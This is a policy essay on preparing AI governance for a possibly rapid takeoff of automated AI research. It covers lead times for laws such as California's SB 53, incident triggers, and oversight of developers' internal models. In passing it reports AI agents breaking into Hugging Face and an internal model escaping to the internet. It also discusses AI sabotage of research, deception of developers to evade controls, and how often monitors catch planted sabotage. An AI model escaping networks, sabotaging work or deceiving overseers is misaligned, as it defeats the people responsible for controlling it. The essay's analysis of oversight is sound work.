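Serazio opens by describing a dangerous new model and an urgent call for a moratorium, then reveals that both date from March 2023. Someone who has heard the same alarm for three and a half years may well stop listening. If takeoff comes in 2035, the people who raised the alarm may have lost their credibility by then, as in the future Ord describes.

Careful forecasts don't fully protect against this. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing. According to the Asterisk essay, three of the authors' medians for when AI would match top human experts were 2028, 2031 and 2031 by publication, and 2030, 2035 and 2033 later in 2025. An uneventful 2027 would be consistent with all of those numbers, but most people will remember the scenario's title rather than its authors'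 medians.

Announcing a public deadline is worthwhile if the likely gain outweighs the likely loss. Suppose an organisation announces that a law must be in force by the end of 2028, which helps if a superhuman AI researcher arrives by then and does harm if not. The early forecast gives a 75 percent chance of arrival by that date, so the gain needs to be more than a third of the loss. The late forecast gives a 20 percent chance, so the gain needs to be more than four times the loss. If both forecasts get equal weight, the gain needs to be at least about equal to the loss.

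Few organisations need to bet on a public date, because they can prepare without one. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years made insurers put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same for the most severe AI risks. An insurer can estimate the cost of an attack on a city without predicting one, so it doesn't lose credibility if the attack never comes. A legislator could similarly ask what a government would do in the first week after a company automated its research, and the answer would be useful whether that happened in 2027 or 2037.

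The loss of credibility also seems modest so far. Coxon's resignation post went viral and made headlines despite the 2023 letter. But AI had improved enormously in between, and the public might have been less forgiving if progress had stalled. A reputation can recover over several years, while a government unprepared for a rapid takeoff may have only months to respond. This difference justifies preparing early, but not claiming more confidence than the forecasts support.

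### Laws written in a hurry

Members of Congress have already proposed some very strong measures. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a bill to ban superintelligence, proposed by progressives who also envision a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. MeriTalk reports that under that bill, a court could force a company to dissolve and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

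Defining what the law forbids is difficult. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether recursive self-improvement includes using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or letting an agent run experiments and pick the best results. Draft text that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) posted in June covers AI that might "autonomously improve, or substantially facilitate the autonomous improvement" of AI. Anthropic reported in May that Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged. A strict judge could decide that this substantially facilitates improvement, which would bring ordinary programming tools under the law. A lenient judge could decide that nothing is autonomous as long as an employee clicks "approve" before each training run, which would exempt a company that had automated everything else.

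Numerical definitions have their own problems. Companies could get around a limit on the share of research that AI does by reclassifying tasks, because they choose what counts as research. A limit on the pace of progress applies only after the acceleration has started, and could penalize a company whose human researchers had a good idea. A rule about a specific act is easier to enforce. For instance, the law could require a named executive to sign off before an AI system starts or changes a training run above a certain size, and an outside test before any internal model helps build its successor. Lorica, who prefers existing laws to new regulation, finds such tests more practical than a ban, though he asks who would set the criteria.

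A vague criminal law may also fail to take effect in time. American courts can strike one down if people cannot tell what it prohibits, and a developer facing dissolution would sue.

The usual reply to the charge of haste is that waiting would make lawmaking more hasty, because legislators who start drafting during an emergency will have only weeks. If they start now, they can test their definitions on real cases. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a temporary committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research. The committee could take evidence from engineers in private and produce a single text, which is quicker than passing a bill through every committee with jurisdiction over the subject.

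Bad laws are hard to repeal, so an expiry date matters more for a rushed law than for an ordinary bill. Suppose a rushed law cuts the risk by four percentage points in the full scenario, which has a 13 percent probability, but raises it by half a point otherwise, because its restrictions push research towards less careful companies. The expected reduction in risk is 0.52 − 0.44, or about 0.08 points. If an expiry date halved the harm in the other scenarios, the reduction would rise to about 0.3 points. A legislator who believes that the danger is near gives up little by accepting an expiry date.

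### Races and emergency powers

Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 *Nature* editorial's concern that stories of all-powerful AI encourage countries to compete for it. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* goes further, arguing that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. If a politician hears that the first country with AGI will dominate the world, trying to get there first is a natural response.

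It is hard to tell how much the warnings added, since commercial competition would have driven companies forward anyway. Their effect probably depends on which warning people hear. People have a reason to race if they hear that the winner will control everything, but a reason to hesitate if they hear that nobody yet knows how to control the winner's AI. Advocates of short timelines often say both in the same briefing. An adviser who wants a slowdown should lead with the evidence of lost control and be wary of winning support by promising national advantage. Officials may worry about China's progress whatever the adviser emphasises, which complicates this choice.

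Urgency can also concentrate power at home. A president who expects a foreign rival to gain a decisive advantage within six months might merge the leading American AI companies, put their research under military secrecy and suspend the usual court review. Each step could look reasonable at the time. If the takeoff did not happen, the president would still control the merged company.

A government with no prepared powers is not necessarily safer, because in a crisis it would stretch its existing ones. A law written in calmer times can specify who may halt a training run, for how long, and which court can overturn the order. It should also require the legislature to vote on any extension. US presidents renewed the national emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, every year for more than four decades, so a rule that lets the executive renew its own powers offers little protection. These safeguards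 belong in the first draft, because an official who already holds an unlimited power has reason to resist adding them later.

### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Most philosophers are suspicious of this reasoning, since a large enough prize can justify almost anything, however unlikely the prize is. Concern about AI can look similar because the possible loss is so enormous that any chance of it seems to justify any measure.

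The probabilities in this dispute are much too large for the comparison to hold. Even on the late forecast, the full scenario has a probability of 4 percent, and people insure their houses against much less likely events. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That principle becomes awkward only at probabilities far below 4 percent.

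The size of the disaster also cancels out when an organisation compares two measures against the same disaster. The ratio of the inspectors' value to the agency's is the same whether the disaster would kill a million people or eight billion.

Errors in the estimated reduction in extinction risk do not cancel when the alternative is a measure against present harms. A programme that cuts the chance of human extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point saves 800,000 lives in expectation. If the estimate is a hundred times too high, the programme still saves 8,000, more than most regulations could be expected to save. A guess about a tiny effect can therefore outweigh everything else, even though nobody can measure whether a policy paper reduced the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point or not at all. An organisation that cares about both kinds of harm can reasonably divide its budget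 between them first and use expected value only within each part.

Pascal's critics also pointed out that there are many possible gods, and that worshipping the wrong one might be punished. Similarly, a governance measure might backfire. If a law has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by one point and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit is only 0.2 points. This uncertainty matters more when the stakes are enormous, because they multiply the harm as well as the benefit. An organisation should therefore insist on a clear account of how a measure would work.

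### Measures both sides support

In the Asterisk essay, Kapoor, Narayanan and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* looked for disagreements about the next few years and found surprisingly few. They all wanted companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand AI. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. Lorica, who thinks a catastrophe unlikely, supports a similar list and adds tighter security around training, which he considers the least controversial proposal. OpenAI had to pause some training in September after an internal model exploited a badly configured network to reach the internet.

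Each of these measures is useful in both futures, though for different reasons:

| Measure | If takeoff is rapid | If change is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on internal models and incidents | Officials learn of an acceleration before any release | Regulators build up a record of real failures |
| Outside auditors | Someone independent tests a model before it helps build the next | Customers and insurers can compare products |
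| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff may be the only people who know | Staff can report ordinary negligence |
| Technical experts in government | Officials can judge an emergency within days | Agencies can write and revise rules for each industry |
| Secure training systems | Models are harder to steal and less likely to escape | Fewer break-ins and accidents |

Disagreement about a measure depends on timelines when the measure has serious drawbacks that only a rapid takeoff would justify. The clearest example is a long pause in automated AI research, which would delay medical and economic benefits for everyone. Another is limiting who may have powerful models. Kapoor and colleagues expect such models to be widely available and would rather prepare for that, while someone who expects a decisive advantage within two years may think a short delay is worth almost any effort. The two sides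 also disagree about how much to rely on outside controls. Kapoor and Narayanan think these will help to manage AI even if alignment is imperfect, but *AI 2027* predicts that they will fail as AI becomes superhuman.

Agreement on a measure can also hide disagreement about its details. Both sides support audits, and an annual audit may be enough if change is slow. But a developer working at ten times today's pace would make ten years' worth of progress between audits, so anyone who takes that possibility seriously needs auditors who are already inside the company and can see each new model before staff start using it.

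## How to tell whether a measure can take effect in time

People who disagree about timelines can agree that outside auditors should work inside the leading companies, but there may still be no auditors there when a takeoff begins. A law usually takes effect some time after a governor signs it, and the officials who must apply it may need another year to learn how. An organisation that counts only the time until a law is signed will overrate measures that are slow to take effect.

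### The stages of lead time

Lead time has five stages: drafting, adoption, entry into force, building capacity and first enforcement. For example, California's SB 53, the first American law on frontier AI, was introduced on 7 January 2025 and signed on 29 September, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. It took legal effect on 1 January 2026, almost a year after it was introduced.

The drafting started well before that, with SB 1047, a similar bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after what MultiState (2025) describes as a massive amount of media and lobbying attention. In July 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Wiener proposed the transparency rules at the centre of SB 53 as amendments to the bill, which the state senate had passed in May. The rules took effect six months after he proposed them, but only because he had a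 failed bill to learn from and another already halfway through the legislature. A legislator starting from nothing is unlikely to match that pace.

The law also needed further work after it took effect. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November, ten months later, California still had to decide, among other things, which companies to cover, how detailed their safety plans should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The state also needed more people who could evaluate AI systems.

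Enforcement takes even longer. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The California attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The state announced a formal investigation in August, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued in mid-November. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", but does not report any claim under SB 53.

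OpenAI had disclosed the break-in in July, so the state needed about four months to get to court, and a ruling will take longer.

### How long recent measures took

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, and it takes effect in January 2027. The enacted law closely follows California's, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomed this similarity as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. But borrowing a text saves time only in drafting, and New York's law still waited six months for a signature and gave companies another year to prepare.

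Illinois was quicker to sign. Its legislature passed SB 315 on 29 May 2026, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the law borrows heavily from those of the other two states. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, but its main addition, an annual independent audit, begins only in January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, which somebody must apply before the audits begin. The early forecast gives a 55 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive before January 2028.

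The European Union took much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators later added rules for general-purpose models. The law entered into force in August 2024, and those rules began to apply a year later. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine their makers.

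Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013. In November 2026, according to The Science Diplomat, they agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

The table starts each measure at its first firm public date, so it leaves out most of the drafting.

| Measure | Start | Adopted | In force | Time from start |
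|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on two Anthropic models | 11 June 2026, government hears of a flaw | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 1 day |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025, bill introduced | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | June 2025, legislature passes bill | December 2025 | January 2027 | about 18 months |
| Illinois, SB 315 audits | May 2026, legislature passes bill | July 2026 | January 2028 | 19 months |
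| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | April 2021, proposal | May 2024 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | 2013, talks begin | no text before late 2028 | unknown | more than 15 years |

### Why one measure takes a day and another a decade

The order in the top row shows how fast a government can move. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. About 24 hours later the Commerce Department barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model.

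The government's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order 18 days later, and public access returned on 1 July.

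This was quick for three reasons. One official could issue the order. The government relied on a 2018 law, so it didn't have to wait for Congress to pass a new one. And Anthropic could comply within minutes by stopping something, whereas Illinois needs auditors who understand frontier models, and there are few of them.

The slowest measures in the table are delayed mostly by the need for agreement. Suppose ten governments must all consent to a text, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of being willing in any given year. All ten are willing in only 11 percent of years (0.8 to the tenth power), so agreement takes about nine years on average. A single government with the same chance takes about 15 months. Real governments influence one another, which can shorten or lengthen the wait, but each additional party with a veto still adds substantial delay. The UN talks work by consensus,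 so any participating state can block a text.

The June measure was quick, but its legal basis was doubtful. The 2018 law concerns exports, and the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on an American server, as noted in a Harvard Law Review analysis cited by Rasser. One of Anthropic's customers sued within eleven days. A measure against a rapid takeoff might have to withstand legal challenges for a year or more.

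The order would also have done little about automated AI research, because it did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using the models internally. The company could have continued much of its research while its customers had no access to the models. Officials had used the power available to them, which was designed for a different problem.

The evidence behind the order was also thin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Rasser found it unclear whether any third party had checked Amazon's claim either. The officials who shut down Fable had about 24 hours to decide. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours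 would have been quite different and much riskier, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes as a warning about accelerated decisions.

### The chance of being ready

A lead time becomes useful for ranking measures once an organisation combines it with a forecast:

P(in force before takeoff) = Σ P(takeoff at date t) × P(measure ready by t)

The chance that a measure is ready in time is a sum over all possible takeoff dates. Each term is the probability of takeoff on that date multiplied by the chance that the measure is ready by then.

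Suppose work on a bill starts in January 2027 and should take 18 months, until mid-2028. The organisation thinks the bill has an 80 percent chance of ever passing and, if it passes, is as likely to be ready before mid-2028 as after. The chance that it is ready by mid-2028 is therefore 40 percent, rising towards 80 percent later. The table applies this to two invented forecasts of when AI takes over AI research, one concentrated on 2027 and one centred on 2031. Every takeoff in the table starts in the middle of its year.

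| Takeoff starts in | Chance bill is ready | 2027 forecast | Product | 2031 forecast | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0% | 70% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 2028 | 40% | 20% | 8 | 5% | 2 |
| 2029 | 65% | 10% | 6.5 | 10% | 6.5 |
| 2030 | 75% | 0% | 0 | 20% | 15 |
| 2031 or later | 80% | 0% | 0 | 65% | 52 |
| Total | | 100% | 14.5% | 100% | 75.5% |

The same bill is about five times as likely to take effect in time under the 2031 forecast. If it would cut the chance of a disaster by eight percentage points once in force, it is worth 6 points under that forecast and 1.2 under the other. The early and late forecasts used for the earlier comparisons each cover a wider spread of dates, and they give the bill about a 27 and 67 percent chance of being in time, if "after 2035 or never" counts as a late date.

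Estimates of the chance that a measure will be ready by a given date should assume that takeoff happens then, because the two may be connected. A world heading for a takeoff in 2028 will probably have frightening incidents in 2027, which could push legislators to act, but it may also have richer AI companies lobbying against the measure. This connection makes little difference under the 2027 forecast, because most of the probability of takeoff falls before any bill could pass. Even if alarm raised the chance of readiness by mid-2028 from 40 to 60 percent, the total chance of the measure being ready in time would rise only from 14.5 to 18.5 percent.

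The right deadline also depends on what the measure does. With r at 1.5, as in the earlier calculations, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast six months after full automation as on the first day, and about 2.5 times as fast after a year. A power to pause training runs could therefore take effect six months after full automation and still be mostly effective, but a rule requiring outsiders to test the first automated researcher before the company uses it would by then be too late to serve its purpose.

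### How preparation shortens lead time

An organisation can improve the odds by winning more support for the bill or by making it ready sooner. Which is better depends heavily on the forecast. Suppose the 18 months consist of three for drafting, six for the legislature and governor, three before the law takes effect, and six to hire staff and write procedures. If the draft is already finished, staff train while the legislature debates, and the law applies from the day it is signed, only the six months for the legislature and governor remain. In the table below, "certain to pass" raises the bill's eventual chance of passing from 80 to 100 percent without changing the timing.

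| Change to the bill | In time, 2027 forecast | In time, 2031 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 75.5% |
| Certain to pass | 18% | 94% |
| Ready a year sooner | 48.5% | 79% |

Under the 2027 forecast, saving a year adds 34 points and winning over the last opponents adds about four. Under the 2031 forecast, saving a year adds about three points and winning over the last opponents adds 19. An organisation that expects an early takeoff should therefore put its effort into drafts, staff and procedures, and accept a weaker coalition. Six months is ambitious for Congress, but California took no longer than that with SB 53's transparency rules.

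The risk of building capacity before a bill passes is that the bill may fail. If it has an 80 percent chance of passing, then one time in five the staff will have trained for a law that was never enacted, although they could still advise the government or work for an auditor. A law that takes effect immediately gives companies no time to build compliance systems. Anthropic had to cut off American users in June for this reason.

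#### Standby authority

A standby power is a legal power that stays inactive until a defined event triggers it. Lawmakers draft and adopt it before an emergency, so that only the decision to use it remains when one occurs. Rasser wants Congress to create emergency remedies designed for AI and an agency that reviews the security of frontier models, so that officials no longer have to stretch export law. Anthropic objected to the June order, but it too said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process.

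The law creating such a power also takes time, so it must pass before anyone needs the power. Chan and colleagues warn that a government might abuse a badly designed mechanism to slow every company except a favourite. That worry has some basis. Three months before the June order, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over how it could use the company's models, and a senior defence official had publicly called its chief executive a liar. Rasser's argument doesn't depend on retaliation, but he thinks an outsider could reasonably suspect personal animosity. A standby law should therefore apply to every developer that meets a published test, with the time limits and court review that any emergency power needs.

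#### Plans, exercises and staff

An emergency plan settles in advance who calls whom, what evidence they need and what they ask the company to do. Chan and colleagues suggest plans for several kinds of emergency, including a loss of control over AI and a sudden shock to employment. They also want governments to work with data centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research workloads. Without that option, an official may have to choose between doing nothing and switching off a whole data centre, which would also cut off the hospitals and banks that use it.

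Running exercises is an easy way to find the gaps. Chan and colleagues recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. A simpler drill could start with a Friday afternoon call reporting that a company's AI has begun training its own successor without permission. Participants might discover that nobody in the government is legally allowed to see the company's logs, or that the only engineer who could read them is away. Rehearsing the June order would probably have shown within an hour that Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans.

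Staff are the hardest part to improvise. After June, Anthropic set up a team to watch at all hours for reports of new ways around its safeguards. A government that expects to respond within days also needs people on call, and it must keep them. If a third of the trained staff leave each year and aren't replaced, only about 30 percent remain after three years. Under the 2031 forecast, the budget should cover keeping a team ready for four years or more before a takeoff, compared with perhaps one year under the 2027 forecast.

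### Triggers

A trigger is an observable event, agreed in advance, that activates a prepared measure. It lets a legislature approve a drastic measure that it wouldn't put into effect today, to be used only if the evidence gets stronger. But a trigger can go off when it shouldn't or fail to go off when it should, and the second has already happened in California. SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the incident fell below the law's threshold, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports. The law counts a loss of control as critical if it causes death or bodily injury, and this one caused neither. A trigger based on conduct, such as an AI system entering an outside computer without permission, would have gone off.

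Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies if the company either observes or expects a large enough speed-up. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report on the company's acceleration, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

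A threshold based on forecasts can warn people before the danger arrives, whereas one based on observations may not. Suppose that the pace of progress doubles every six months, that officials want a measure in force by the time the pace reaches four times normal, and that measuring the pace and activating the measure take three months each. The measurement will be six months old when the measure takes effect, so officials must act on a measured pace of twice normal, even though that pace would not be dangerous in itself. METR's work at Anthropic took eleven weeks, so three months is realistic.

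The weakness of relying on expectation is that someone has to judge what to expect. Anthropic makes that judgment itself, and it has commercial reasons to declare early or late. If its July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, as METR found plausible, the public could have been warned months sooner. If nostalgebraist is right that a new training method caused most of the acceleration, the expected further speed-up may not come, and November's declaration would then look like a false alarm.

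Different analyses of the same Anthropic scores disagreed widely, so even an observed speed-up is open to dispute. A usable trigger has to specify the index, the comparison period and the calculation method. It should also specify who certifies the result, how quickly that person must decide, what action follows and what would end that action. Chan and colleagues note that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators companies must report, so a government would have to request new data to run such a trigger today.

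Because of measurement error, lowering a trigger reduces missed alarms but increases false ones. METR's main estimate was 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If errors of that size are typical, a trigger set at a reading of 2 would go off 15 percent of the time when the true figure was only 1.7, and would fail to go off 19 percent of the time when it was 2.3. A trigger set at 1.7 would fail to go off only 3 percent of the time when the true figure was 2.3, but would go off half the time when it was 1.7.

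It makes sense to tie less disruptive measures to the low reading and more disruptive ones to the high reading. At 1.7, inspectors could move into the company and emergency staff could go on call. A false alarm would waste some salaries. A halt to automated research could wait for a reading well above 2, confirmed by a second method, because a mistaken halt would do far more harm than the 18 days without Fable did.

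Governments also need a scale for rating how serious an alarm like the one behind the June order is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates each way around a model's safeguards by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June finding would score very low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same. The scale could prevent another hasty shutdown, but companies are writing it for their own products, and it doesn't cover automated AI research.

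### What can wait until AI can help

Some measures cannot be ready before an early takeoff, whatever an organisation does, but a few of these can wait. If AI systems turn out to be highly capable and trustworthy, they might need only a week to draft a technical standard that would now take a committee three years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that aligned superintelligence could solve some problems for us, but give several reasons why others cannot wait for it.

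Some problems arise before people have built an AI they can trust to help, such as an AI sabotaging safety research during a takeoff. Waiting can also close off opportunities. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. While the United States and China are both unsure who will lead, each has a reason to accept terms that protect whichever falls behind. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to bargain.

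Physical delays are another obstacle, because even with a perfect design, tamper-proof monitoring equipment takes time to manufacture and install in data centres. Early decisions can also set precedents. If the first company to automate its research does so without any outside check, the next will expect the same treatment. And someone has to decide who gets help from AI. A legislature that has only a public model, while the leading developer uses a far better one internally, can't rely on AI to catch up, so a guarantee of access for courts, auditors and legislators should come early.

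Even when AI gives excellent advice, people have to decide whether to act on it. An AI could write a bill overnight, but legislators would still have to understand it and vote on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

An organisation can often split a measure into parts that are urgent and parts that can wait. For a public agency that needs five years to become competent, the urgent parts are its founding law, its right to enter a company and its access to the best models, which could all be in place within about 18 months. Detailed manuals for inspecting future models could wait until AI can help write them. This relies on trustworthy AI arriving in time. If it doesn't, the agency will have the right to enter a company without knowing what to look for, so it should hire at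 least a few experienced inspectors from the start.

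## Oversight and control of the leading developers

Early in a takeoff, a leading AI company's most important model would probably be in use by its staff but not on sale. It might also have fewer restrictions than the company's public models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies often do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Internal systems may also be able to change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

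If takeoff is slow, outsiders can study a developer's internal models once they are released as products, about a year later. If timelines are short, the decisive events may happen before any release. Oversight therefore has to cover models that only the developer's staff can use, and someone has to be able to overrule the executives who control those models.

### What companies must report

California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their own use of their models, and to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from that use. The table compares the three laws. It draws on the California text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and accounts of the Illinois law in Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase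 of AI regulation* (2026) and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The entries on registration and on New York's lack of whistleblower rules come partly from Kwon and Casper.

| Requirement | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of internal-use risk | every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company picks | every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts | every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
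| Report of a critical safety incident | within 15 days | within 72 hours | within 72 hours |
| Developers must register | no | yes | yes |
| Whistleblower protection | yes | no | yes |
| Independent audit | no | no | yearly, from 2028 |

In California and New York, an incident can count as critical even if it hurts nobody, provided that a model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls and materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. This provision matters most for automated research, since an AI that sabotages an experiment injures no one. But the developer is the first to judge whether the risk rose materially, and deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

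Other duties depend on vague terms. A framework must describe how the company reviews its safety measures before using a model "extensively" in-house, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither California nor New York defines the word. A company could let one model run most of its experiments and still call this a trial. Companies also decide for themselves which changes to a model are large enough to report. In one of Kwon and Casper's examples, a company assesses a system in January and then retrains it a little every day. By March the system may be very different, although no single change was large enough to require disclosure.

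The state eventually gets the next summary, but not the test results or logs behind it, and it has no independent way to check what the company wrote. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be required to submit these summaries. The rule also excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, so it may deter lying but will do little to prevent sincere statements that are too optimistic.

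European law may reach further. Kwon and Casper read the EU's AI Act as covering systems that a company puts into service for its own use. They argue that its exemption for scientific research would not protect a company using AI to speed up commercial model development. The EU's code of practice is a set of detailed commitments that developers can sign to help show compliance. Signatories must update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially, for instance because it gets new tools. However, they decide for themselves whether a change is material, and the detailed report is due only once the model is on the market. Under a note in the Act's preamble, a model counts as being on the market once its maker builds it into a system in service, so the report might be due earlier. Nobody has tested that reading, and if it fails, European officials will mostly see a general description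 of the company's procedures until something goes wrong.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would let the US energy department request code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Its main sanction is a ban on releasing the model, which would not affect a company that had no plans to release it. Kwon and Casper also object that officials can't request material from developers they have never heard of. This is a smaller problem for the leading developers, because officials already know which companies they are, but officials also need to know which models those companies are running.

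Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, such as work the company relies on, or on how much computation it uses. Basing them on what the system does fits the danger better but depends on the company's own description, while computation is easier to check but may miss a dangerous system. On a short timeline, a good compromise would be to require a report whenever a company gives an AI permission to start or change large training runs, since the company's own systems should record that permission. Such reports would be a small burden and would remain useful in a slow takeoff, although in that case regulators would learn much of the same information when the model reached customers.

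### Signs that AI is taking over research

Companies could also report figures that show how far automation has gone. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen:

| Indicator | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | whether AI could do the work |
| Scores of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | whether people still add anything |
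| Share of planted sabotage attempts that oversight catches | whether the company would notice a hostile AI |
| Tests for deception, sabotage and cheating | how closely people need to watch a model |
| Yearly fall in the computation needed for a fixed score | how fast software is improving |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | whether safety teams gain as much as other teams |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | whether AI is setting priorities or approving training runs |
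| How researchers spend their time | whether they still check AI's work |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | whether the checking is good enough |
| Attempts by AI to subvert real research | whether the need for oversight is growing |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | whether AI is replacing them |
| Division of computing power among activities | whether AI researchers are taking over the chips |
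| Computing as a share of research spending | whether chips are replacing salaries |
| Actions AI may take with and without approval | how much the company has delegated |

None of these indicators is reliable alone. A company that spends $9 billion on computing and $1 billion on researchers has a computing share of 90 percent. If it buys twice as much computing, the share rises to 95 percent even if AI does no more of the research than before. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading the indicators together. They would worry if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work also increased.

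One proposal is for governments to collect four figures confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts at subversion, how computing power is divided, and computing's share of spending. Totals protect trade secrets, but they could hide what a leading developer is doing. Suppose five companies of equal size each use 10 percent of their chips to run AI researchers, and one of them raises its share to 60 percent. The industry figure rises only to 20 percent, which looks like gradual change everywhere. Officials preparing for a rapid takeoff therefore need figures for each company.

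The results of the sabotage test also need careful interpretation. Suppose a company's AI runs 10,000 experiments a week and sabotages one in a thousand. If oversight catches 95 percent of these attempts, it will miss about one every two weeks but catch nine or ten a week, so staff will know they have a problem. Rarer and better hidden sabotage would be more dangerous, and the test might miss it because the AI in the test acts on human instructions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that the test measures whether automated monitoring works, not whether the people in charge still understand the research.

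The same paper reports that Anthropic publishes figures on automation and oversight without stating what values would trigger limits. An official who receives such a figure can't tell from it when to act, so a reporting rule should come with at least a provisional threshold.

Chan, Winter and colleagues want reports to cover how companies divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. This would help settle whether a shortage of computing power would stop a takeoff. They also want to know how a company decides to use these systems more widely and who supervises them. Governments should start collecting this data early, because a sudden change is hard to recognise without earlier figures. The data would be at least as useful in a slow takeoff, when there would be time to learn which indicators predict anything.

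### Auditors

An auditor can check the figures. Wilson Sonsini explains that the Illinois law requires a developer to give its auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. The auditor reports on whether the company followed its safety framework and how good its internal controls are. The company may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details before sending the report to the state. DLA Piper found no explicit right for any state body to see the full version.

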